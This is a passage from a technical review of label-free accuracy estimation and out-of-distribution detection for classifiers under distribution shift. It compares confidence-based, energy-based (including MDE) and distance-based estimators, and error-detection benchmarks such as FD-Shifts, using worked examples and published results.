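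Confidence intervals don't remove the bias either. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) derives intervals for average confidence, which help show how much an estimate might vary by chance. But an interval computed from biased confidences can be narrow and still exclude the true accuracy. In the paper's tests on synthetic data with two-class models, average confidence often beat more complex estimators under covariate shift, though the ranking depended heavily on the case.

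For ATC, Garg and colleagues prove a bound on the error that comes from fitting the threshold on a finite sample of $n$ labelled source inputs. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimated and true error rates on the source distribution differ by no more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 3.0 points with 10,000 labelled images and 0.3 points with a million. It applies only to the source, so labelling more source images can't establish whether the number of right answers below the threshold will still equal the number of wrong answers above it on the target.

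### The requirements side by side

| | Detector of new classes | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be right | The decision on each input | The total | The total |
| Pairs the score should order | Known above unknown | None, if it is calibrated on the target | Right above wrong, so that the estimate follows changes in accuracy |
| Whether mistakes can cancel | No | Yes | Yes |
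| Effect of an order-preserving rescaling of all scores | None, if the threshold is refitted | The estimate changes | None, if the threshold is refitted |
| What must carry over to the target | The scores of known inputs relative to the threshold | The match between average confidence and accuracy | The balance between right answers below the threshold and wrong answers above it |
| Effect of more unlabelled test inputs | No improvement in individual decisions | Less random error, same bias | Less random error, same bias |

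## Energy used for both tasks

A detector compares the energy of one image with a threshold. In the example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph had an energy of −11.19 and an image of a house number had an energy of −7.11, so a threshold of −9 accepts the photograph and flags the house number. An accuracy estimator needs one number for the whole test set. At the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference, Peng and colleagues presented tests of the average energy and a statistic they call Meta-Distribution Energy (MDE) for this purpose. The average still reflects how high or low the energies are, which is what a detector relies on, but MDE discards that information.

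### Average energy

The average energy of a test set of $N$ inputs is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i).$$

Peng and colleagues found that average energy rose as accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly strong artificial fog. A likely reason is how training constrains the logits. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ALSA* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the training loss never pushes all the logits up or down together. Their mean therefore tends to stay small, and an image can have a very low energy only if its logits are far apart.

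With two classes, logits of 3 and −3 give an energy of −3.00, while logits of 0.5 and −0.5 give −0.81. If the logits have a mean of zero, the energy can't exceed −0.69 with two classes or −2.30 with ten. Fog that makes the classes harder to tell apart moves the logits closer together, which raises the energy towards this maximum.

An average energy of −8.5 is not an accuracy, so Peng and colleagues convert it by regression, which for CIFAR-10 means a line fitted to 95 corrupted versions of the labelled test images. If the line passed through an average energy of −10 with an accuracy of 90% and one of −7 with 60%, it would be $\hat{a} = -0.1\bar{E} - 0.1$, and a new set with an average energy of −8.5 would get an estimate of 75%. MDE goes through the same procedure. (The published formula for accuracy actually counts wrong answers, but this slip would only reverse the slope of the line.)

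### MDE measures spread

Writing $E_i$ for the energy of input $i$, the published formula is

$$\text{MDE} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{E_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{E_j}}.$$

The fraction is a softmax over the inputs in the test set, instead of over the classes. It gives each input a share of a total of one, with the largest share going to the input with the highest energy, and MDE averages the negative logs of these shares. Peng and colleagues describe the result as a smoother representation of the test set than the average energy. A little algebra gives a more exact description. Splitting the log of the fraction, and writing the sum over $j$ as $N$ times a mean, turns the formula into

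$$\text{MDE} = \log N + \left[ \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{E_j} \right) - \bar{E} \right].$$

The bracket is zero when all the energies are equal, and positive otherwise. Adding a constant $c$ to every energy raises both terms in the bracket by $c$, so MDE does not change. It therefore measures how spread out the energies are, but not their overall level. For a single input it is always zero, so MDE itself can't serve as a detector.

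Rounding Liu and colleagues' two energies to −11 and −7 gives some small test sets on which to compare the statistics:

| Energies of four inputs | Average energy | MDE | Inputs flagged at a threshold of −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11, −11, −11, −11 | −11 | 1.39 | 0 |
| −11, −11, −11, −7 | −10 | 3.05 | 1 |
| −11, −11, −7, −7 | −9 | 2.71 | 2 |
| −11, −7, −7, −7 | −8 | 2.10 | 3 |
| −7, −7, −7, −7 | −7 | 1.39 | 4 |

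The detector accepts every input in the top row and flags every input in the bottom row. Both rows have an MDE of 1.39 ($\log 4$), but their average energies are easy to tell apart.

The middle rows show that MDE is not symmetric. One high energy among three low ones gives a larger value than one low energy among three high ones, although the variance is the same, because the exponential gives high energies much more weight. MDE also rises and then falls as the share of high-energy inputs grows. In a larger set with the same two energies, it peaks when about 23% of the inputs are at −7 and is nearly the same at 5% and 60%. A line fitted to MDE would predict the same accuracy for those last two sets, even though the detector flags twelve times as many inputs in the second.

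Real energies vary continuously. If they follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the log of the mean exponential is $\bar{E} + \sigma^2/2$ in a large enough sample, so the bracket is half the variance. It equals 0.5 for a standard deviation of 1 and 2 for a standard deviation of 2. Only experiments can show whether a wider spread goes with higher or lower accuracy. Peng and colleagues report that classes with higher MDE also had higher accuracy, which fits the ceiling described above. On clean images the energies range from very low to fairly high, and heavy corruption may compress them near the top.

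### The size of the test set

The $\log N$ term depends on the number of images, not on the classifier. Including every image twice raises MDE by $\log 2$, or 0.69, but leaves accuracy, average energy and the bracket unchanged. The term affects the fitted line because test sets differ in size. Each corrupted CIFAR-10 set has 10,000 images, while CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection for the same classes, has about 2,000, so its smaller size alone lowers its MDE by about 1.61.

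Peng and colleagues' published procedure fits the line directly to MDE and does not adjust for the size of the set. However, their error on CIFAR-10.1 was only 0.86 percentage points, and an uncorrected shift of 1.61 in MDE would probably have caused a much larger error, so the experiments may have equalised the set sizes in some way. Anyone applying the published formula can avoid the problem by subtracting $\log N$ from MDE or by drawing samples of equal size.

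Comparing test sets of equal size is safer because, when energies vary widely, a few of the highest dominate the mean of the exponentials. If energies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, the inputs that contribute most lie about four standard deviations above the average, a level that only about one input in 30,000 exceeds. A set of 2,000 images will usually contain none of these inputs, so its bracketed term will be well below the theoretical value of 8.

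### The theorem behind MDE

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem that connects MDE to the training loss. For input $i$ with true label $y_i$, it takes the difference between the input's term in MDE and its loss. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the theorem puts this difference at

$$\Delta_i = \frac{z_{y_i} - z_{\max}}{T},$$

where $z_{y_i}$ is the logit of the true label and $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit. The difference is zero if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong, and they conclude that its sign reveals the accuracy.

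The theorem can show whether a prediction is correct only if the label $y_i$ is already known, because otherwise nobody can tell which logit is $z_{y_i}$. Anyone who knows the label can simply compare it with the predicted class. The theorem therefore does not, by itself, provide an estimate of accuracy from unlabelled data.

The proof also has a gap. At a temperature of 1, subtracting the loss of input $i$ from its term in MDE gives

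$$\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{E_j} + z_{y_i}.$$

This still depends on the energies of all $N$ inputs. The next line of the proof keeps only input $i$ in the sum, which leaves $E_i + z_{y_i}$. That is the log of the probability the classifier gives to the true label, or minus the loss. MDE drops out because the MDE of a single input is zero. The remaining statement about the loss is correct. At temperatures near zero, the loss is zero for a right answer and positive for a wrong one, but this does not depend on the spread of energies across the test set.

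A test based on the sign of the log probability also fails when the temperature is above zero. The experiments use $T = 1$, where the log probability of the true label is always below zero. The classifier correctly labels the sharp cat from the earlier examples with a probability of 0.95, which gives a log probability of −0.05, so the test would count this answer as wrong, along with every other answer.

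No proof could establish the connection between energy and accuracy without further assumptions. For example, swapping a cat-and-dog classifier's two logits for every photograph would lower its accuracy from 90% to 10%. Each photograph's energy would stay the same, because the sum of exponentials doesn't depend on the order of the classes, so average energy and MDE wouldn't change either. The evidence that these two statistics track accuracy therefore has to come from experiments.

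### Results in 2024

Peng and colleagues fitted lines on artificially shifted sets and tested them on natural ones. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points, including those for the nuclear norm, which is higher when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. MNLI is a language task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training data | Nuclear norm | Average energy | MDE |
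|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.42 | 2.88 | 1.78 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.84 | 3.23 | 2.15 |
| ImageNet | 8.63 | 7.52 | 5.48 |
| MNLI | 8.44 | 7.23 | 5.76 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 4.26 | 3.21 | 2.93 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 3.67 | 2.86 | 1.62 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 4.49 | 2.90 | 2.24 |

MDE had the lowest error in every row. Averaged over the seven rows, the error was 5.25 points for the nuclear norm, 4.26 for average energy and 3.14 for MDE, so plain averaging of the energy accounts for nearly half of MDE's improvement over the nuclear norm. MDE's error also varied widely between test sets. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, it was 0.48 points on CINIC-10, which consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and 4.78 on STL-10, another collection of photographs.

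Comparisons with the other methods are less even. On the CIFAR-10 shifts, average confidence had an error of 8.61 points and ATC 8.15. The paper describes softmax scores as estimating accuracy through a mean, a difference or a threshold, and MDE as using regression. ATC's threshold uses only labelled source data, while MDE's regression line also used the known accuracies of 95 corrupted sets. Much of the gap may therefore come from those sets rather than from a better score.

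The correlations support this reading. Across the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, R² was 0.954 for average confidence and 0.957 for average energy, so a straight line fits both almost equally well. Yet on the natural sets, the error was 8.61 for average confidence and 2.88 for average energy. Average confidence would probably have come much closer if it had been given its own line. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, average energy had a clearer advantage, with an R² of 0.964 against 0.766.

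All these relations were weaker on MNLI. MDE's R² was 0.680, compared with 0.973 on CIFAR-10, though still higher than average energy's 0.595 and the nuclear norm's 0.496. The MNLI line was fitted to about a dozen collections of sentence pairs, some of them deliberately difficult, rather than to 95 corruptions of the same images. An error of 5.76 points is respectable under those conditions, but the line leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, which makes it a weak basis for deciding whether to keep a system in service.

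MDE's estimates also got worse when classes were uneven. Peng and colleagues removed images from some classes in mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 sets and found MDE fairly robust as long as the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common one. At 0.2 or below, its errors became serious, though they were still smaller than those of the nuclear norm. The algebra offers a possible reason, which is that if a classifier tends to give cats lower energies than dogs, changing the mix of cats and dogs changes the spread of energies, even if accuracy within each class stays the same. Peng and colleagues also list adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to fool the classifier, among the extreme shifts on which MDE sometimes does poorly.

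Part of MDE's success has been credited to built-in temperature scaling, but the default temperature is 1, which scales nothing. On CIFAR-10 with one network, the estimation error was 1.72 points at a temperature of 0.01, 1.78 at 1 and 9.50 at 10. As the temperature approaches zero, energy approaches the negative of the maximum logit, so the other logits seem to have added nothing useful here. At very high temperatures, differences in energy reflect differences in the mean logit, which training leaves nearly constant, and the estimates get much worse.

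*MANO* (2024), a later paper that introduces a rival estimator, reversed the ranking of MDE and the nuclear norm. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reported an average R² of 0.955 for MDE, 0.995 for the nuclear norm and 0.996 for the new method. Peng and colleagues had reported 0.973 for MDE and 0.935 for the nuclear norm. The networks differed, and each new method did best in the paper that introduced it, so neither ranking is very reliable.

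*MANO* reports that, on a wide residual network, MDE had an R² of 0.930 but a rank correlation of only 0.809, while every other method had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. One would expect this pattern if MDE rose and then fell among the mildly corrupted sets, as it does in the four-input example, but the correlations alone can't confirm this explanation.

### Energy under the same calibration as softmax

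Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues applied the same calibration methods to several scores, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of the information available to it. Their tool, MOVAL, applies temperature scaling, DoC and ATC to each score, using labelled source data but no corrupted sets or regression. They compared the maximum softmax probability, energy, entropy and Doctor, a score based on the sum of the squared probabilities. The comparison excluded MDE, because MOVAL needs a score for each input.

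Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues first convert energy to a probability-like score by reversing its sign, rescaling it using the largest and smallest uncalibrated scores, and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. The rescaled numbers depend heavily on the extremes. If the reversed energies range from 3 to 15, values of 11 and 7 become 0.67 and 0.33. If one unusual image raises the maximum to 19, the same values become 0.50 and 0.25, although the classifier's answers haven't changed.

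The table gives mean absolute errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, with one calibration setting shared by all classes. The two CIFAR classifiers were trained on classes of very uneven size and tested on 95 corruptions. The skin-lesion classifier was tested on seven collections from other sources.

| Test data | Calibration | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
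| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 6.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | DoC | 11.7 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATC | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Temperature scaling | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | DoC | 9.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATC | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Skin lesions | Temperature scaling | 11.0 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| Skin lesions | DoC | 15.3 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Skin lesions | ATC | 8.3 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

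Energy was by far the worst of the three under temperature scaling. With ATC, it was the best on CIFAR-100 and skin lesions but the worst on CIFAR-10. ATC only compares each score with a threshold, so the scale of the energies hardly affects its estimates.

Temperature scaling is a poor fit for energy. With its sign reversed, the energy score is $T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$. Raising $T$ always increases this score, at a rate equal to the entropy of the softmax probabilities at that temperature, so the score rises fastest for the images the classifier is least sure about. For the sharp and blurred cats in the earlier examples, raising $T$ from 1 to 5 increases the scores from 4.05 and 1.71 to 6.19 and 4.47, narrowing the gap between them from 2.34 to 1.72. Lowering $T$ can't take the score below the maximum logit. Calibration may therefore fail to reach the right average, or reach it by weakening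 the contrast between clear and doubtful images.

Energy did worse still in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a medical scan. Precision here is the share of pixels marked as a structure that belong to it. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues left energy out of their precision estimates because of its "consistently poor performance". On brain scans from 12 unfamiliar scanners, they estimated the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the structure that the model finds. The error for energy was 54.0 points with all four methods: temperature scaling, DoC, ATC, and ATC after temperature scaling. The identical errors suggest that the estimates were stuck at one value, perhaps because of the clipping.

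Energy had the lowest error on the same scans when each class had its own settings and ATC was applied after temperature scaling. Its error was 16.8 points, compared with 28.8 for the other three scores. The same score can therefore be the worst or the best on the same data, depending on how it is calibrated.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend averaging several calibrated estimates. Averaging gave accuracy errors of 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 on skin lesions, lower than those of any score in the table. But they chose different combinations for different tasks and metrics, so a user with a new task would still have to choose one. They also suggest treating wide disagreement between the scores as a warning that the shift may be severe.

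### A more flexible calibration of logits

Energy compresses all the logits of an input into one number. ALSA, the method of Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, instead learns which combinations of logits tend to go with right answers:

1. It places a number of reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled source images.
2. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance of a right answer for nearby inputs, and its influence fades with distance.
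3. Training adjusts the position, strength and reach of every anchor to fit the right and wrong answers on the source data.
4. The estimated accuracy of a new set is the average of the estimated chances. Inputs far from every anchor count as random guesses, with a chance of $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

ALSA measures distance by the angle between two logit vectors, which ignores their magnitude, even though the argument for ALSA is that softmax discards useful information about magnitude. For example, ALSA can't distinguish logits of (4, 1) from (8, 2) because they point in the same direction, whereas both softmax and energy can. ALSA can distinguish (4, 1) from (3.5, 0.5), which softmax can't because the difference between the logits is the same. Any advantage ALSA has must come from distinctions of this second kind or from its flexible fit.

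The results are mixed. The better of ALSA's two versions had an error of 0.61 points on CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 4.59 for ATC. But ATC had a lower error than ALSA on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (2.28 against 4.18), and COT had a lower error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images (2.41 against 6.56). The comparison did not include MDE. A more detailed model of the source data evidently doesn't guarantee a better estimate once the data change.

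### Why a fitted line can rescue energy

DoC assumes that accuracy changes by one point for every point of change in the average score. That assumption is at least plausible when the score is a probability, but it is arbitrary when the score is an energy.

In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 90% to 60% as average energy rose from −10 to −7. If an engineer rescales the energies by dividing them by a range of 12, the rise of 3 becomes 25 points and DoC estimates an accuracy of 65%. With a range of 16, the estimate is 71%. The two estimates differ only because the range depends on the most extreme images in the set used to define it.

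Fitting a line to many corrupted sets estimates the slope as well as the starting point, here ten points of accuracy for each unit of energy. If the engineer rescales the energies and refits the line, the slope changes to compensate and the estimate stays at 60%. The method requires only that the statistic vary with accuracy from one set to the next. The energies don't have to resemble probabilities, or even separate right answers from wrong ones within a test set. This is why energy can do badly under temperature scaling in MOVAL and still do well in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

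The line applies to only one classifier, however, so an engineer has to fit a new line for each classifier. MDE may also take the same value at two different accuracies, in which case the line can't predict both correctly.

Such a line does not improve a detector. Converting every energy $E$ with $-0.1E - 0.1$ changes a threshold of −9 to 0.8, and the detector still flags exactly the same images.

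## Test sets that contain unknown classes

Changed conditions and new classes often arrive together. A wildlife camera in a new forest takes pictures in different light, and some of them show species that the classifier never learned. In a simpler invented case, a cat-and-dog classifier receives 1,000 foggy photographs, of which 800 show cats and dogs and 200 show aeroplanes. A detector flags 360 of them:

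| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog, right answer | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Cat or dog, wrong answer | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Aeroplane | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

### Several accuracies for one test set

Someone could reasonably call any of these figures the accuracy:

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer, among known classes | 600 / 800 | 75% |
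| A right answer, among all inputs | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| A right answer, among accepted inputs | 500 / 640 | 78% |
| A right answer that the detector accepts, among known classes | 500 / 800 | 62.5% |
| A flag, among unknown classes | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| An accepted right answer or a flagged wrong one, among all inputs | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |

The 75% isolates the effect of fog. The 60% also depends on the number of aeroplanes, so the same classifier would score 50% if there were 400 of them. The 78% covers only the answers that reach the user, so a detector could raise it by accepting just a handful of very clear photographs.

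Researchers in open-set recognition, who build classifiers that label known classes and reject unknown ones, often report several performance figures. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019) measures accuracy separately on known and unknown inputs (62.5% and 60% here), then averages the two. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021) also reports accuracy over all inputs, but warns that this figure varies with the ratio of unseen classes.

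Wang and colleagues call the 76% outlier-aware accuracy. Averaged over all thresholds, it was 0.661 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.655 for energy on a standard ResNet-50. Energy had the higher average AUROC for detecting shifted images, at 79.35 against 78.11. The differences are small, but the order of the two scores reverses when the metric counts correct classifications.

### What a closed-set estimator reports

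If every input belonged to a known class, the 75% and the 60% would be the same number, so an estimator built on the closed-set assumption doesn't need to distinguish them. Its settings come from labelled images of known classes, so its target is the 75%. But it receives all 1,000 photographs and cannot exclude the aeroplanes.

Suppose ATC is exactly right about the cats and dogs, with 600 of the 800 above its threshold. Write $\pi$ for the share of unknown inputs in the set, $a_K$ for the accuracy on known classes and $u$ for the share of unknown inputs above the threshold. The estimate is then

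$$\hat{a} = (1 - \pi)\,a_K + \pi u .$$

If no aeroplane scores above the threshold, ATC's estimate is 60%, which is the accuracy over all inputs. If 150 aeroplanes do, the estimate is 75%, which is the accuracy on known classes. If all 200 do, the estimate is 80%, which is too high on either definition. The estimate can match either accuracy by chance, and the unlabelled data can't show which one, if any, it matches.

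Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give a rough idea of $u$. Their network was about 95% accurate, so ATC would set its threshold so that about 95% of source images score above it. FPR95, which uses almost the same threshold, averaged 51% for the maximum softmax probability. ATC would therefore count about half the unfamiliar images as correctly classified. If such images made up a fifth of a test set, ATC would overestimate the accuracy over all inputs by about ten percentage points.

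Other estimators have the same problem as ATC and average confidence. Agreement-based estimators count an aeroplane as correctly classified if both networks call it a cat. With the earlier energy line, $\hat{a} = -0.1\bar{E} - 0.1$, an aeroplane with an energy of −7 adds 0.6 to the estimated number of correct answers.

There is little research on estimating accuracy when the test set contains unknown classes. *MANO* calls the closed-set assumption standard, and Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues still make it in 2026. They deal mainly with changes in how images are acquired. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) warns that Deng and Zheng's regression method may fail on data with entirely different classes. Nobody seems to have published an accuracy estimator designed for test sets that mix known and unknown classes.

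### Whether a particular answer is wrong

Judging whether the classifier's answer to a particular input is wrong falls between the two tasks. It is done for each input separately, as detection is, but it depends on whether the label is correct, as accuracy does. The aeroplanes and the mislabelled cats all count as failures, while a foggy cat with the right label does not.

The invented detector is better at finding wrong answers than at finding new classes. It catches 60% of the aeroplanes, the new class, and wrongly flags 30% of the cats and dogs. When it is scored on wrong answers instead, it catches 260 of 400 (65%) and wrongly flags 100 of the 600 right answers (17%). Most of the cats and dogs it flagged had been misclassified, so they count as false alarms in the first score but as correct detections in the second.

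In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers usually justify OOD detectors as protection against wrong answers, but test whether they identify outliers. This rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, tests whether a score separates wrong answers from right ones.

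Its main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one accepts answers one at a time, from most to least confident, records the error rate among the accepted answers after each addition, and averages these rates. If five answers in this order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is about 0.20. Lower values are better. The AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the confidence score, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes to detect.

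AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy by design. ConfidNet trains an extra network output to predict whether an answer is right. On CIFAR-100, it separated right from wrong answers better than softmax with dropout, which averages predictions over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so dropout had the lower, and so better, AURC, at 6.7% against 7.3%.

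FD-Shifts covers six training datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, tissue slides and wildlife photographs. Its tests include ordinary images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes, and new classes, some similar to the known ones and some very different. For the tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the known images that the classifier got wrong, so that the results would reflect only the new classes. As a result, no test contains all three groups from the foggy example.

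These are the AURC values, as percentages, for a pre-trained vision transformer that had learned CIFAR-100:

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Similar new classes (CIFAR-10) | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| Very different new classes (SVHN) | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |

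Softmax had the best (lowest) value wherever the classes were known, but not when they were new. Across all the collections, no published method beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of shifts. Methods from OOD research did best on new classes that were very different from the known ones, but their results on similar classes were inconsistent. The Mahalanobis distance had the best value in the table on CIFAR-10, but its value on unseen species from wildlife cameras was 36.0%, compared with 26.7% for softmax.

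Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical error that may have made softmax look worse in other studies. At the usual 32-bit precision, probabilities very close to 1 round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, computing softmax in 64 bits raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 85.85 to 94.90. The maximum logit avoids this error because it is computed before softmax is applied.

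AURC also has a weakness, which is that a wrong answer near the top of the ranking can raise it sharply. If the wrong answer in third place moves up to first, the error rates become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the average jumps from 0.20 to 0.50. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the number of accepted wrong answers by the size of the whole set at every step. The same move then raises the average only from 0.16 to 0.24. Switching to this measure substantially changed the ranking of 13 scores on five of six datasets, so small differences in AURC deserve little weight.

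### Defining rejection by the model's own errors

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose to make correctness the definition of what a detector should reject:

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} \text{accept} & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

The correct decision is to reject every input from a new class, but to reject an image of a known class, whether clear or foggy, only if the classifier gets it wrong, meaning that the predicted class $f(x)$ differs from the true class $y$. Rejecting all images with changed conditions would therefore be correct only if the classifier got every one of them wrong, and accepting them all would be correct only if it got every one right.

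On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 36.2%, and a version trained with CLIP had 60.6%. Averly and Chao tested how well a threshold on the maximum softmax probability could reject all of these images, so each accepted image counted as an error. The method accepted 71.6% of the images for the standard network and 92.3% for the CLIP version. A test that treats every rendition as something to reject therefore penalises the more accurate classifier for being confident in correct answers.

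They then tested five detection scores with several ImageNet classifiers. For every classifier, the maximum softmax probability was best at finding mistakes on ordinary images. It was also generally best at separating right from wrong answers in changed conditions, but no score was consistently best for new classes. These results agree well with FD-Shifts, even though the classifiers and measures differ.

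The definition also suggests a stricter threshold. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 source images, a threshold that accepts 950 of them accepts at least 50 mistakes. Averly and Chao instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified images, which is 855 here. In their tests, this reduced the share of new-class images wrongly accepted with each score, and the maximum softmax probability improved the most. Setting this threshold requires source labels, which are usually available.

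Saying that a detector should reject the inputs its classifier gets wrong settles the dispute over changed conditions and matches the harm that most users want to prevent. But the inputs to reject then depend on the classifier. Two classifiers tested on the same photographs make different mistakes, some easier to detect than others, so their detection results are hard to compare. Under a definition based on classes, an aeroplane should be rejected whichever cat-and-dog classifier is tested. That definition also suits someone who wants to discover new species or decide which classes to add, because a list of the classifier's mistakes would mix new species with badly lit photographs of familiar ones.

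Lucky guesses are another difficulty. If fog reduces some cats and dogs to grey smears, a classifier that guesses will get about half of them right. A detector meant to reject the classifier's mistakes should then accept the lucky half and reject the rest, although the pictures contain nothing to distinguish them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a definition that avoids this. Under it, a detector should reject inputs outside the model's scope, which is the set of inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, so all the smears would be rejected. But someone has to decide what accuracy is acceptable and which inputs to group together when measuring it.

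The difference between the definitions also matters when building a detector. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training sets often contain images that the finished classifier gets wrong. A detector modelled on the whole set may accept similar images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, removing such images produced better detectors of errors. The same experiments showed that comparing detectors on OOD detection does not identify the one that best detects errors.

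### Right answers that a detector removes

In the foggy example, the detector reduces the number of wrong answers that reach the user from 400 to 140, but it also removes 100 right ones. This is worthwhile if a person reviews the 360 flagged photographs, since 260 of them had wrong answers. If the system discards them instead, it loses a sixth of its right answers.

The loss is hard to notice without labels. Fog has raised the detector's false alarm rate on cats and dogs to 30%. Suppose the rate was 5% on source images. An engineer who assumes it is still 5% would conclude from the 360 flags that the set contains at least 326 aeroplanes, when it contains 200.

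Good classifier design also makes it harder to detect changed conditions from a classifier's outputs. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that designers choose network structures and training images so that harmless changes, such as moving an object within the picture, don't affect the predictions. Outlier exposure has the opposite effect and, as described earlier, can reduce accuracy in changed conditions.

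### Filtering before estimating accuracy

A detector of wrong answers also provides an accuracy estimate, which is the fraction of inputs it accepts. In the example, it accepts 640 of 1,000 inputs, so the estimate is 64%. This is close to the true accuracy of 60% over all inputs because the 140 mistakes it accepts nearly balance the 100 right answers it flags. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) addresses both estimating accuracy and identifying individual mistakes. Its method requires a lot of computation because it trains a new group of networks for every test set.

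A cheaper method borrows a distance check from OOD detection. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, argue that confidence is unreliable for inputs far from the training data, and add a second condition to ATC:

1. For each input, they take the features from the layer before the logits and compute the average distance to the 25 nearest training images.
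2. They set a distance limit $\delta$ that 99% of held-out source images satisfy.
3. They count an answer as right only if its confidence $c$ exceeds ATC's threshold $t$ and its distance $d$ is below $\delta$.

$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[c(x_i) > t\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[d(x_i) < \delta\big]$$

Inputs that are too far away stay in the total and count as wrong, which is correct for aeroplanes. Suppose all 200 aeroplanes and 600 of the cats and dogs have confidence above the threshold, so the ATC estimate alone would be 80%. If the distance check rejects 150 of the aeroplanes and 30 of those cats and dogs, the estimate falls to (570 + 50) / 1,000, or 62%.

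Roschewitz and Glocker did not test this case, because they assume that the classifier's task still applies to every input. Across their 13 tasks, a version with a separate distance limit for each predicted class reduced ATC's error by a median of 30%. These are some of the mean absolute errors, in percentage points:

| Shift | ATC | ATC with distance check | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to sketches | 6.05 | 3.28 | 4.62 |
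| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 5.70 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.52 | 15.96 | 15.17 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons | 45.98 | 26.21 | 12.61 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 7.15 | 9.13 | 7.72 |

The check can only lower ATC's estimate, so it helps when ATC overestimates accuracy and can make the estimate worse otherwise. On the paintings, sketches and cartoons, the check may reject too many images that the classifier labels correctly. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that an estimate that is too low at least prompts someone to investigate. On the wildlife data, they blame a held-out set that lacked some of the known classes, which led to a poorly set distance limit.

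The distance check would also miss new classes whose features resemble those of known classes, such as the dogs that Li, Lu and colleagues showed to a network trained on cats. Choosing better features is hard without knowing the new classes. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, detection improved on ImageNet-OOD but got worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

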